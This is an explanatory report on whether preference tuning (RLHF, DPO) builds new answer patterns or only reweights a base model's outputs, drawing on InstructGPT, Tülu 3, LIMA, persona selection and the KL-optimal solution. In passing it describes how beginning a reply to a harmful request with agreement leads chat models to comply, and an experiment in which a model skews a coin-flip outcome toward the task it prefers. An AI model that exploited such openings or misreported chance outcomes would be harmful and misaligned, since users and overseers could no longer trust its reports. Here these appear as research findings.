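# Does RLHF Build New Patterns of Generation or Only Reweight Existing Ones?

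## How a text predictor is turned into an assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Developers apply it to a model that has already learned to predict text, as one of the steps that turn it into a chatbot. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers agree that a model answers differently after RLHF, but they dispute the nature of the change. Some hold that the training builds lasting patterns of generation into the model, such as recurring answer structures, habits of style, and a tendency to head towards a foreseeable ending. Others hold that it only makes some of the earlier model's outputs more likely and adds no capability. Both claims compare the model before and after RLHF, so this section starts with what the model does beforehand and then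 explains what each step changes.

### What a base model does with a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. An answer is a chain of such draws, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the chain:

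$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, and y_t the token at position t. Each sampled token changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. After "There are three reasons", for example, a list is by far the most likely continuation.

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the token that came next in the training text. This objective does not favour answering a question over continuing the text in some other way. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. This continuation is a good prediction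 because lists of questions are common on the web.

A case from OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, suggests that a base model may be able to answer a question even when it produces something else. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of the program's lists was for. GPT-3 produced four options lettered A to D, as if the question came from an exam paper. They add that GPT-3 does answer this question about half the time, though they chose the prompt to illustrate the point, so that figure is not a general rate. The answer and the exam options were both likely continuations, and random sampling determined which one appeared. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): GPT-3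 treats a request as text on some random webpage and guesses at the pattern.

Users of GPT-3 learned to work around this by writing prompts that a good answer would naturally follow, for instance by putting a few worked examples before the question, which is called few-shot prompting. Ouyang and colleagues compared their own method against this approach. Two of them each spent an hour searching for the best prefix, and they used the best one found as a baseline.

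### The three steps of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT models from GPT-3 using a three-step procedure that most later accounts of RLHF treat as the standard.

The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors wrote answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. They had made up most of the prompts themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but every document is now a request followed by a good answer. Lambert explains that developers now also use a fixed template to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. They count prediction errors only on the answer, so that the model does not also learn to write the user's questions. Ouyang and colleagues found that after one pass over the data, the model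 was already getting worse at predicting held-out example answers, yet training for up to 16 passes kept improving how people rated what it wrote.

SFT shows the model one answer per prompt and gives no information about which other answers would be worse. The second step adds this information by having contractors rank the model's answers, which is often easier than writing them. They ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The judgements are noisy. Two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged only once to save money.

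From these pairs the researchers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers the first of two answers is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

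where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts: adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all pairs, where y_w is the answer that the contractor preferred and y_l the other one, and this pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that produces a score. In a test in which Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of their contractors and held others out, the models predicted the preferences of the first group 72% of the time and of the held-out group 70% of the time, which is close to the rate at which contractors agreed with one another.

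Each pair records which answer a contractor preferred, but not why. The contractor may have chosen it because it was correct, complete, or nicely laid out. Any feature that separates preferred answers from the others in the data will therefore raise the score, whether it concerns substance or presentation.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt from a further set of about 31,000, writes an answer, and gets the reward model's score for it. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. No person takes part at this stage. With π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the objective is

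$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. D_KL is the average, over the model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the model and its probability under the reference model, and β sets how heavily this difference is penalised. Without the penalty, the model would drift towards odd texts that happen to score well, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty also preserves variety and keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The reference model is the model after SFT, not the base model, so it matters which of the two someone means when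 they claim that RLHF only reweights what was "already there".

The contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had the few-shot prefix. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Each step brought part of the gain, with prompted GPT-3 ahead of plain GPT-3, the SFT model ahead of that, and the model after reinforcement learning first. These figures measure how often people prefer an answer, which is what the procedure optimises, so a small model can win without containing more knowledge than a large one. Scores fell on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation. Raising β did not fix this, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix ordinary pretraining text into the third step to recover most of the loss.

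### The shortcut

Reinforcement learning on a language model is unstable, and it is expensive because it requires holding several large models in memory at once and generating new answers throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training.

The idea rests on a piece of algebra. Because the KL-penalised objective has a known exact solution, one can turn the relation around and express the reward through the probabilities of the tuned model: r(x, y) equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is very hard to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that one can calculate directly from a set of preference pairs:

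$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The step is larger when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. In their experiments, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. DPO has the same objective as RLHF, but it learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, while PPO learns from answers the model writes as it trains. This report calls both methods "preference tuning".

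### Pipelines of 2025 and 2026

The later recipes keep the first step and change most of what follows. The best documented early example is *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which trains Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and releases a copy of the model after every stage. RLVR replaces preferences with a program that checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, or whether the text obeys an instruction such as a word limit. The model earns a reward only if its output passes.

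The published scores of the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, give a first impression of what the stages contribute.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (a model judges chat answers) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

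DPO raised the score for chat answers by nearly twenty points and left factual recall unchanged, which looks like a change in style. It also had effects outside chat, raising the exam score by two points and lowering the mathematics score by more than three before RLVR brought it back up. These results come from single training runs, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence.

The other change is who judges the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that goes through the same three stages. In one block of 125,000 pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote every preferred answer and a model with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected one. The larger model's answer was assumed to be better, and nobody compared the two. In a second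 block of 125,000 pairs, a GPT model judged the answers, so "human feedback" is now a rather loose name for the process.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DPO on such pairs improved the reasoning version of the model, while further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered its scores on every task in the evaluation. The useful signal was therefore in the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers.

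The order of SFT, DPO and RLVR also varies between models. Lambert describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 in 2025 with a long run of RLVR in the middle, then a second round of SFT, and then a final run that mixed verifiable rewards with preference rewards. Training ends differently for several models from 2026. Their developers train specialist models by SFT and reinforcement learning, then merge the specialists' skills into one final model by training it on its own outputs with the specialists as teachers. The assistants people use today have therefore usually been through several kinds of training, so comparing an assistant with its base model does not isolate the effect of preference tuning.

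### The same question, answered twice

Releases like Tülu 3 allow a cleaner comparison because the models before and after DPO are both public. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the textbook, Lambert prints one answer from each 70-billion-parameter model to the prompt "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?"

The SFT model writes four paragraphs. It defines the term, lists forms of feedback, explains that reward functions are hard to write by hand, and closes with difficulties, such as cost and inconsistent feedback, and a few applications. The DPO model starts with a definition and a contrast with ordinary reinforcement learning. It then gives five numbered points with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges, each under its own heading, and a closing paragraph about current research. Its answer is roughly twice as long, although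 the developers had used a variant of DPO that corrects for length.

Lambert remarks that the two answers contain similar information, as one would expect of models with the same base, and that preference tuning has added structure, formatting and length. This is broadly right, since both answers cover robotics, games and language applications, as well as the problem of expensive and unreliable feedback. But only the second explains that an agent can infer a reward function from pairwise comparisons, which is central to the method. The first mentions preferences only as one item in a list, though it also mentions reward hacking (an agent's finding unintended ways to score well), which the second omits.

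In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), published when InstructGPT was released, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike suggested that the training procedure "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. They reasoned that the training could teach the model little because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That is a reason to expect small additions, but it doesn't show that there were none. The share has also grown since then. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took about 5% as many processor hours as pretraining.

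The pair of answers also cannot show whether the DPO model learned something the SFT model did not have, or whether training only made a different presentation of the same material more likely. Each answer is a single sample from a model that could have written many others. The SFT model surely gives some probability to an answer with numbered points and bold labels, and perhaps to one that explains how a reward function is derived from comparisons.

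## The rival claims and how to test them

Someone who thinks preference tuning only reweights existing patterns will say that the two Tülu answers contain the same material and that training made one layout more likely. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposes that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, its term for the training that comes afterwards, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model might continue a question with many kinds of text, from exam papers to helpful replies, and each kind makes up part of the distribution it samples from. On this hypothesis, later training makes the model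 draw on the helpful replies, but pretraining has already settled what those replies can contain.

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model. To test this, they fine-tuned one on 1,000 example answers, without any preference data, and took the quality of the result as strong support for that view.

Such a test can refute the hypothesis more easily than it can confirm it. A blog post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, argues that the hypothesis is vague but must be false if its corollary is false. A true corollary would not prove the hypothesis, because even if a thousand examples can produce a good assistant, a few hundred thousand preference judgements might add something that those examples did not contain. The LIMA model also never went through RLHF, so its success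 can show that a developer may not need RLHF for some purposes, but not what RLHF does to a model.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and found that task performance kept improving, following a power law. With suitable training, the models also got better at learning new knowledge and using it to answer questions that require several facts. These results are evidence against a sweeping claim about post-training, but they are weaker evidence about RLHF because the study varied the number of fine-tuning examples, not the number of preference judgements.

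### A view without a name

The opposing view is that tuning installs structures that organise whole answers. It has no established name or founding text, so one has to assemble it from remarks by people who mostly hold a weaker version of it.

The nearest statement is in Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a 2026 course. He says that SFT teaches a model to answer questions and often to repeat specific sequences of tokens, whereas preference tuning modifies "completions as a whole" and makes the model more flexible. *Lecture 13* of the same course has useful terms for this. "Features" are the sequences of words a model repeats, and "behaviors" are the ways those sequences link together. The lecture is about character training, a kind of post-training meant to put traits and manner into the weights so that the model has a stable persona in every conversation.

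One reason to expect such an effect from RLHF is that a contractor who ranks two answers has read both to the end, so the ranking can depend on how the parts fit together, such as whether the conclusion addresses the opening or the list covers the points announced in the introduction. Because the score covers the whole answer, reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of every token in it, including the first. A model trained this way could learn to write openings that prepare for a particular ending. The training signal permits such patterns, but whether they form is an empirical question.

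The full pattern-building view would claim that the structures are new, that they govern whole answers, and that they let the model do things it could not do before. Lambert does not go that far. In the same lecture, he says base models determine the ceiling and the job of post-training has been to reach it.

### Style that carries content

Lambert also objects to the phrase "just style transfer", which became a common way to dismiss RLHF. He argues that style is tied to the information itself, and cites books such as *Sapiens*, which reached a huge number of readers by retelling stories.

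A language model that writes out its intermediate steps can build on them when it reaches the answer. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when they wrote many of their example answers to acknowledge the question before answering it. In preliminary experiments, this consistent format generally improved performance, and they suspected that it helped the model form a chain of reasoning. If they were right, the "formats" and "capabilities" that the hypothesis separates overlap here.

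Lambert also claims that preference tuning, done well, raises scores on popular evaluations. His example is Meta's Llama 3 chat models, which he says were more succinct and clever than others of their time. They ranked very high on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. But Arena votes record preferences, so like the InstructGPT comparisons, they are weak evidence that the models could solve more problems.

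Lambert's own caveats support the same conclusion. Many groups used preference tuning to raise their scores on automatic chat tests without a matching gain on Arena. Heavy use of DPO or PPO can severely damage a model's mathematics or coding, and Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2023 that DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. After DPO, Tülu 3's scores rose on exam questions and fell on competition mathematics. Lambert's cases support the claim that preference tuning can make answers better to read and use, and sometimes raises task scores.

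*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a piece in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours in the base model. It compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine and then improves the car greatly through aerodynamics and other changes. Its author's team raised the average score of a small open model, OLMoE, from 35 to 48 by redoing the post-training and leaving most of the pretraining alone.

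In that piece, Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of tests. Yet in *Lecture 1* he quotes a 2026 restatement of the hypothesis, which no longer mentions formats and holds that post-training only surfaces knowledge from pretraining, and says it matches his intuition. He thus disagrees with Zhou and colleagues about how much post-training matters but largely agrees with them about where the capabilities come from.

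The elicitation account's weakness is that it's hard to refute. Lambert grants that post-training can teach new skills, but he says it is difficult to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that pretraining covered it. Under that assumption, one can attribute to the base model almost any skill that appears after tuning, unless someone has specified beforehand what would show that the base model lacked it.

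### Selecting a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, take another position between the two in *The Persona Selection Model*. They start from the fact that a base model has to predict text by many kinds of people and about many kinds of characters, and so learns to simulate them. In their account, post-training then elicits and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

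The strictest version of this idea treats fine-tuning as conditioning, in the sense of probability theory. Suppose that the base model's predictions are a mixture over hypotheses h about who is writing:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_h p(h \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, h)$$

Training on an answer y raises the weight p(h | x) of every kind of author who would have been likely to write y, and lowers the weight of the others. The way each author writes, p(y | x, h), does not change. Because each author has a full set of habits, reweighting authors could produce large, recurring patterns across whole answers without adding any new way of writing.

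Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong. In one of their experiments, a user tells the Assistant that a coin flip will decide its task, which will be a problem about dice if the coin lands heads and a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, including some with heads and tails swapped, the model favoured whichever outcome led to the more agreeable task, while its base model mostly stayed near even odds. The effect appeared in the user's words even though post-training had targeted the Assistant's replies.

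They also describe a case that points the other way. When a request for a poem about cats lacked the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the request as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might, instead of responding to it. So post-training had left much of the old text predictor in place, though it had still changed more than the model's replies.

Their thought experiment shows why "selecting" and "building" are hard to distinguish. In it, a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer well in general but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to speak as Bob about the Olympics and as Alice about everything else. Every sentence would still come from a character learned in pretraining, but the later training would have added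 the switch between them.

### Three questions in one dispute

Suppose tuning raises the share of answers with numbered points and a closing caveat from 1% to 95%. The model now has a recurring answer structure, but the range of answers it could give is the same as before. Both "new pattern" and "reweighting" correctly describe this change.

The disagreement becomes testable when split into three questions. Is a pattern seen after RLHF absent from the base model or only rare in it? Does it organise whole responses or only the choice of words? Does it let the model succeed at new tasks? Any combination of answers could be true, so evidence on one question does not settle the others.

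### Absent or only rare

One can test these claims by measuring how often a model produces any answer with a given structure. Testing for strict absence wouldn't work, because a language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. The probability of one particular answer isn't useful either, because even a typical long answer is extremely improbable. An answer of 300 tokens, each of which had a 50% chance, has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, so nobody would see the base model write it again, even if the base model wrote it in the first place.

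The reweighting view is more plausible if the base model gives a numbered answer with a closing caveat once in 200 tries, or readily after a short instruction. The pattern-building view is more plausible if nobody can find that structure in a very large sample or elicit it with any prompt, and if the base model also assigns low probability to the tokens that carry the structure when given a finished answer. Finding the pattern is stronger evidence than failing to find it, because even after 100,000 samples without a single case, we can be 95% confident only that the pattern occurs less than about three times in 100,000.

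The model after SFT needs the same check. If a structure is missing from the base model and common after SFT, SFT introduced it, and RLHF at most made it more frequent.

### Whole answers or only words

If tuning affects only word choice, the tuned model's answers will share favourite phrases, but the points they make and the order of those points will vary as much as before tuning. If tuning organises whole answers, independent answers to one prompt should follow the same outline. One sign of this would be anchor spans, which are stretches of text that appear in many of those answers.

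A shared outline does not by itself show that tuning built anything large, because the opening of a reply can determine much of what follows, even in a base model. Marks and colleagues mention this effect in attacks on chat models, where once a reply to a harmful request begins with agreement, the most likely continuation is to comply. Tuning could therefore reorganise an entire answer by slightly changing the first few tokens, with predictive patterns learned in pretraining producing the rest.

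One test is to have the base model continue from the tuned model's opening sentence. If the base model produces the same structure as the tuned model, tuning has mainly changed how answers begin, and the reweighting view is right about the rest. The pattern-building view would gain support if the base model lost that structure while the tuned model kept it, especially if the tuned model returned to it after a researcher inserted a digression.

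### When a model has a capability

Whether a tuned model can solve problems that its base model can't depends on what "can" means. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 10,000 tries before tuning and nine times in ten afterwards. Someone who asks only once will almost always get a wrong answer from the base model and usually get a right one from the tuned model, but the base model could already solve the problem if sampled tens of thousands of times. Researchers call the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries pass@k. If the tries are independent, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on a single try.

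| Tries allowed | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 63% | practically 100% |
| 23,000 | 90% | practically 100% |

One try with the new model is about as good as 23,000 tries with the old one, so a definition of capability has to include a budget. A model has a capability if it can succeed at a task within a stated budget of samples, prompting or further training. Elicitation means making a model reliably show a capability that it already has under a larger budget. By these definitions, tuning gave this model a new capability if the budget is one try, but elicited an existing one if the budget is 23,000.

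The larger sampling budget is useful only if one can recognise the correct answer among thousands of wrong ones. A program can often do this for mathematics or code, but there may be no such check for legal advice or medical questions. Without one, the base model's rare correct answers are of little use.

The same improvement in reliability can also count as elicitation on a short task and as a new capability on a long one. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right 63% of the time. It will complete all 20 about once in 10,000 tries. If tuning raises the figure for each step to 99.5%, the model succeeds nine times in ten, though it has learned no new steps. On a problem of 100 steps, the tuned model still succeeds more than half the time, but the base model succeeds only about once in 10²⁰ tries, too rarely to detect with any feasible amount of sampling.

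Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the budget in information instead of tries. They object that the original hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, which lets supporters and critics talk past each other. Their replacement is the length of the shortest program P that reaches a target score δ on a task T when it has access to the model's weights θ:

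$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\,\}$$

A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems without a model would presumably be very long, because it would have to interpret English before it could calculate. With a good model, a short prompt might be enough. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. Prompts, fine-tuning examples and changes to the weights all count towards the program's length, so we can compare them on a single scale.

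The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that are complex without the model can be solved by short programs that use it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to set a threshold for "short", and they study the trade-off between program length and score instead. They find that a base model can reach strong scores but may need a very long program, and that post-training shortens the program by several orders of magnitude. Both sides can use this result, since the base model did contain most of the needed information and post-training made it far easier to reach.

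The measure is limited because nobody can compute the shortest program. Any program that works gives only an upper bound, and failing to find a short one does not show that none exists. The measure also does not count the work of finding the program. A short prompt that brings out a skill may exist, but people might never find it without a search that takes as much compute as training.

On new tasks, evidence favors the reweighting view if the base model catches up with the tuned one on the same problems when given more samples, prompts or examples. It favors the pattern-building view if the tuned model solves problems that the base model still fails with as many of these as researchers can feasibly provide, especially if unreliable steps cannot explain the failure. Marks and colleagues cite findings on each side. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn encryption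 schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, as one would expect if training mostly elicits existing abilities. Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models appeared to acquire the ability from scratch. This shows that further training can add a capability, but chess puzzles have checkable solutions, so it remains unclear whether training on human preferences can do the same.

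## What the mathematics of the training objective allows

Exactly one distribution over answers maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty. It is the reference model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on that answer's reward. This result is the strongest formal argument for the reweighting view.

### The exact solution

For a single prompt x, the objective is an average over the answers that the model π writes:

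$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Since r equals β log e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all answers do not add up to one. Dividing by their sum, Z(x), turns it into one:

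$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every π. The second term is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity, provided that Z(x) is finite and π gives probability only to answers that have nonzero probability under the reference model.

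Z(x) drops out when one compares two answers to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Two answers with the same score therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as before training. An answer with probability zero stays at zero however high its reward, since zero times any factor is zero. On this argument, RLHF can only shift probability among the answers that the reference model could already give, which statisticians call the support of its distribution.

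### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution, multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well it accounts for the evidence, and rescales the results to add up to one. Here the reference model is the prior, and e^(r/β) is the factor representing the evidence.

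The paper's example is a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the factor e^r equals that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. One could sample from π* without any training by drawing texts from the reference model and keeping each with probability e^r, so in this case the ideal result of RLHF is equivalent to the reference model with a filter on its output.

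In the strict version of persona selection, training changes only the weights of the authors a model can simulate. This is a similar update, but the formula allows somewhat more because it also reweights the answers each author might give. If people liked bluntness, a blunt author would become more prominent and would also give its highest-scoring blunt answers more often.

This reading depends on the KL penalty, because without it even a perfect reward would make the model collapse onto its top-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues note that reinforcement learning without the penalty ruins language models, while some methods work well without reinforcement learning by fitting the model to a target distribution. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because of the updating, not because it maximises reward.

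### A worked example

Suppose that all answers to a prompt fall into three kinds, that answers of the same kind get the same score, and that β is 0.25.

| Kind of answer | Reference probability | Reward | Factor e^(r/β) | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paragraphs | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Numbered points | 0.099 | 1 | 55 | 0.58 |
| Numbered points and a closing caveat | 0.001 | 2 | 2,981 | 0.32 |

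The third kind goes from one answer in a thousand to almost one in three.

Suppose a fourth kind has a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and the same reward of 2. Preference tuning makes it about 300 times more likely, but its probability at the optimum is still only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so in practice nobody will see it.

This last result depends heavily on the numbers. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how models trained by RLVR collapse onto a single strategy, derives a lower bound for the option with the highest reward. If its reference probability is q and it leads every alternative by at least Δ points, its probability at the optimum is at least

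$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\, e^{-\Delta/\beta}}$$

For q = 10⁻¹², this reaches one half when Δ is 27.6 times β, which is a lead of 6.9 points at β = 0.25, 2.8 points at β = 0.1 and 0.28 points at β = 0.01. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.28 points means that people prefer the answer 57% of the time. So at the weakest penalty in that range, a slight preference can make a one-in-a-trillion answer the most common one at the optimum.

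PPO would still not find a one-in-a-trillion answer, because it learns only from the model's own samples, and such an answer will not appear among them in any run of realistic length. This limit comes from sampling rather than the formula, and DPO avoids it because its answer pairs can come from other sources. A larger model wrote the preferred answers in half of Olmo 3's pairs, so some of those answers may have been very improbable for the model being trained.

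### Limits of the support argument

Softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities, never returns exactly zero, so the claim that training leaves zero probabilities at zero rules out no outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same fact to argue that a model trained with a KL penalty cannot collapse, since every option keeps a nonzero probability. This is correct but gives little reassurance, because a nonzero probability can be as small as one in a billion.

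The formula also allows much larger changes than the word "reweighting" suggests. For any target distribution q that gives every answer some probability, the reward β log(q/π_ref) makes q the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses a reward of this form to reach a chosen target exactly. By this standard, an excellent mathematician's output is a reweighting of a poor one's. All that remains of the argument is that no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^((r_max − r_min)/β), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. In the worked example, this limit is 2,981. The reweighting view therefore needs a claim about how far a particular reward and β can move a model, which the support argument alone does not supply.

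Actual training may not reach the optimum either. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that π* may be a distribution that no setting of the model's parameters can express. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that their result describes the limit of training, whereas developers may stop early, once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference model. It reports that early stopping and an explicit KL penalty differ little in practice, but that with early stopping the exact equivalence with Bayesian updating no longer holds.

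The formula also treats each prompt separately and assumes a reward for every possible answer. Training covers only a sample of prompts and answers, and each update changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. An update's effect on other prompts depends on how the network generalises.

This gap is easy to see in DPO. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, observe that losses of this type specify only the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer, not how the probability of each should change. Suppose both answers start at a probability of 1%, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.05%. The loss improves because the preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one. But both have become rarer, and nearly 1.5 percentage points of probability have moved to answers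 outside the comparison.

Some recipes also run several rounds of preference tuning, using the model from each round as the reference model for the next. The exponents then add up, so with the same reward throughout, n rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/n. In the worked example, a second round would raise the third kind of answer from 32% to 97%.

Resetting the reference also changes what the model can find by sampling. For example, a variant might make up one in a thousand answers of the third kind and get the same reward as the rest. The original model would produce it once in a million answers. After two rounds, the model would produce it about once in a thousand, often enough for the reward model to score it and for training to build on it. A model could move in steps this way to answers that it would never have sampled at the start. Whether long reinforcement learning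 runs do this is an empirical question.

Other methods, such as SimPO, a relative of DPO, leave the reference model out of the objective, so no term keeps the trained model close to it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes SimPO's strong results on several benchmarks. The formula for π* doesn't apply to such methods. Training still starts from the reference model, but the probabilities at the optimum no longer depend on it.

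### Small shifts across a long answer

Suppose an answer involves 20 choices, such as whether to open with a definition, start a list or put a label in bold, and the reference model picks a particular option half the time for each choice. It picks all 20 of those options in about one in a million answers. If tuning raises each probability from 0.5 to 0.9, all 20 appear together in about 12% of answers, roughly 127,000 times as often as before.

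After RLHF, several token choices that were even have become lopsided, and an outline that was practically absent before now appears in one answer out of eight. Much of the dispute between "reweighting" and "new pattern" could come from whether people compare the two models token by token or by whole answers.

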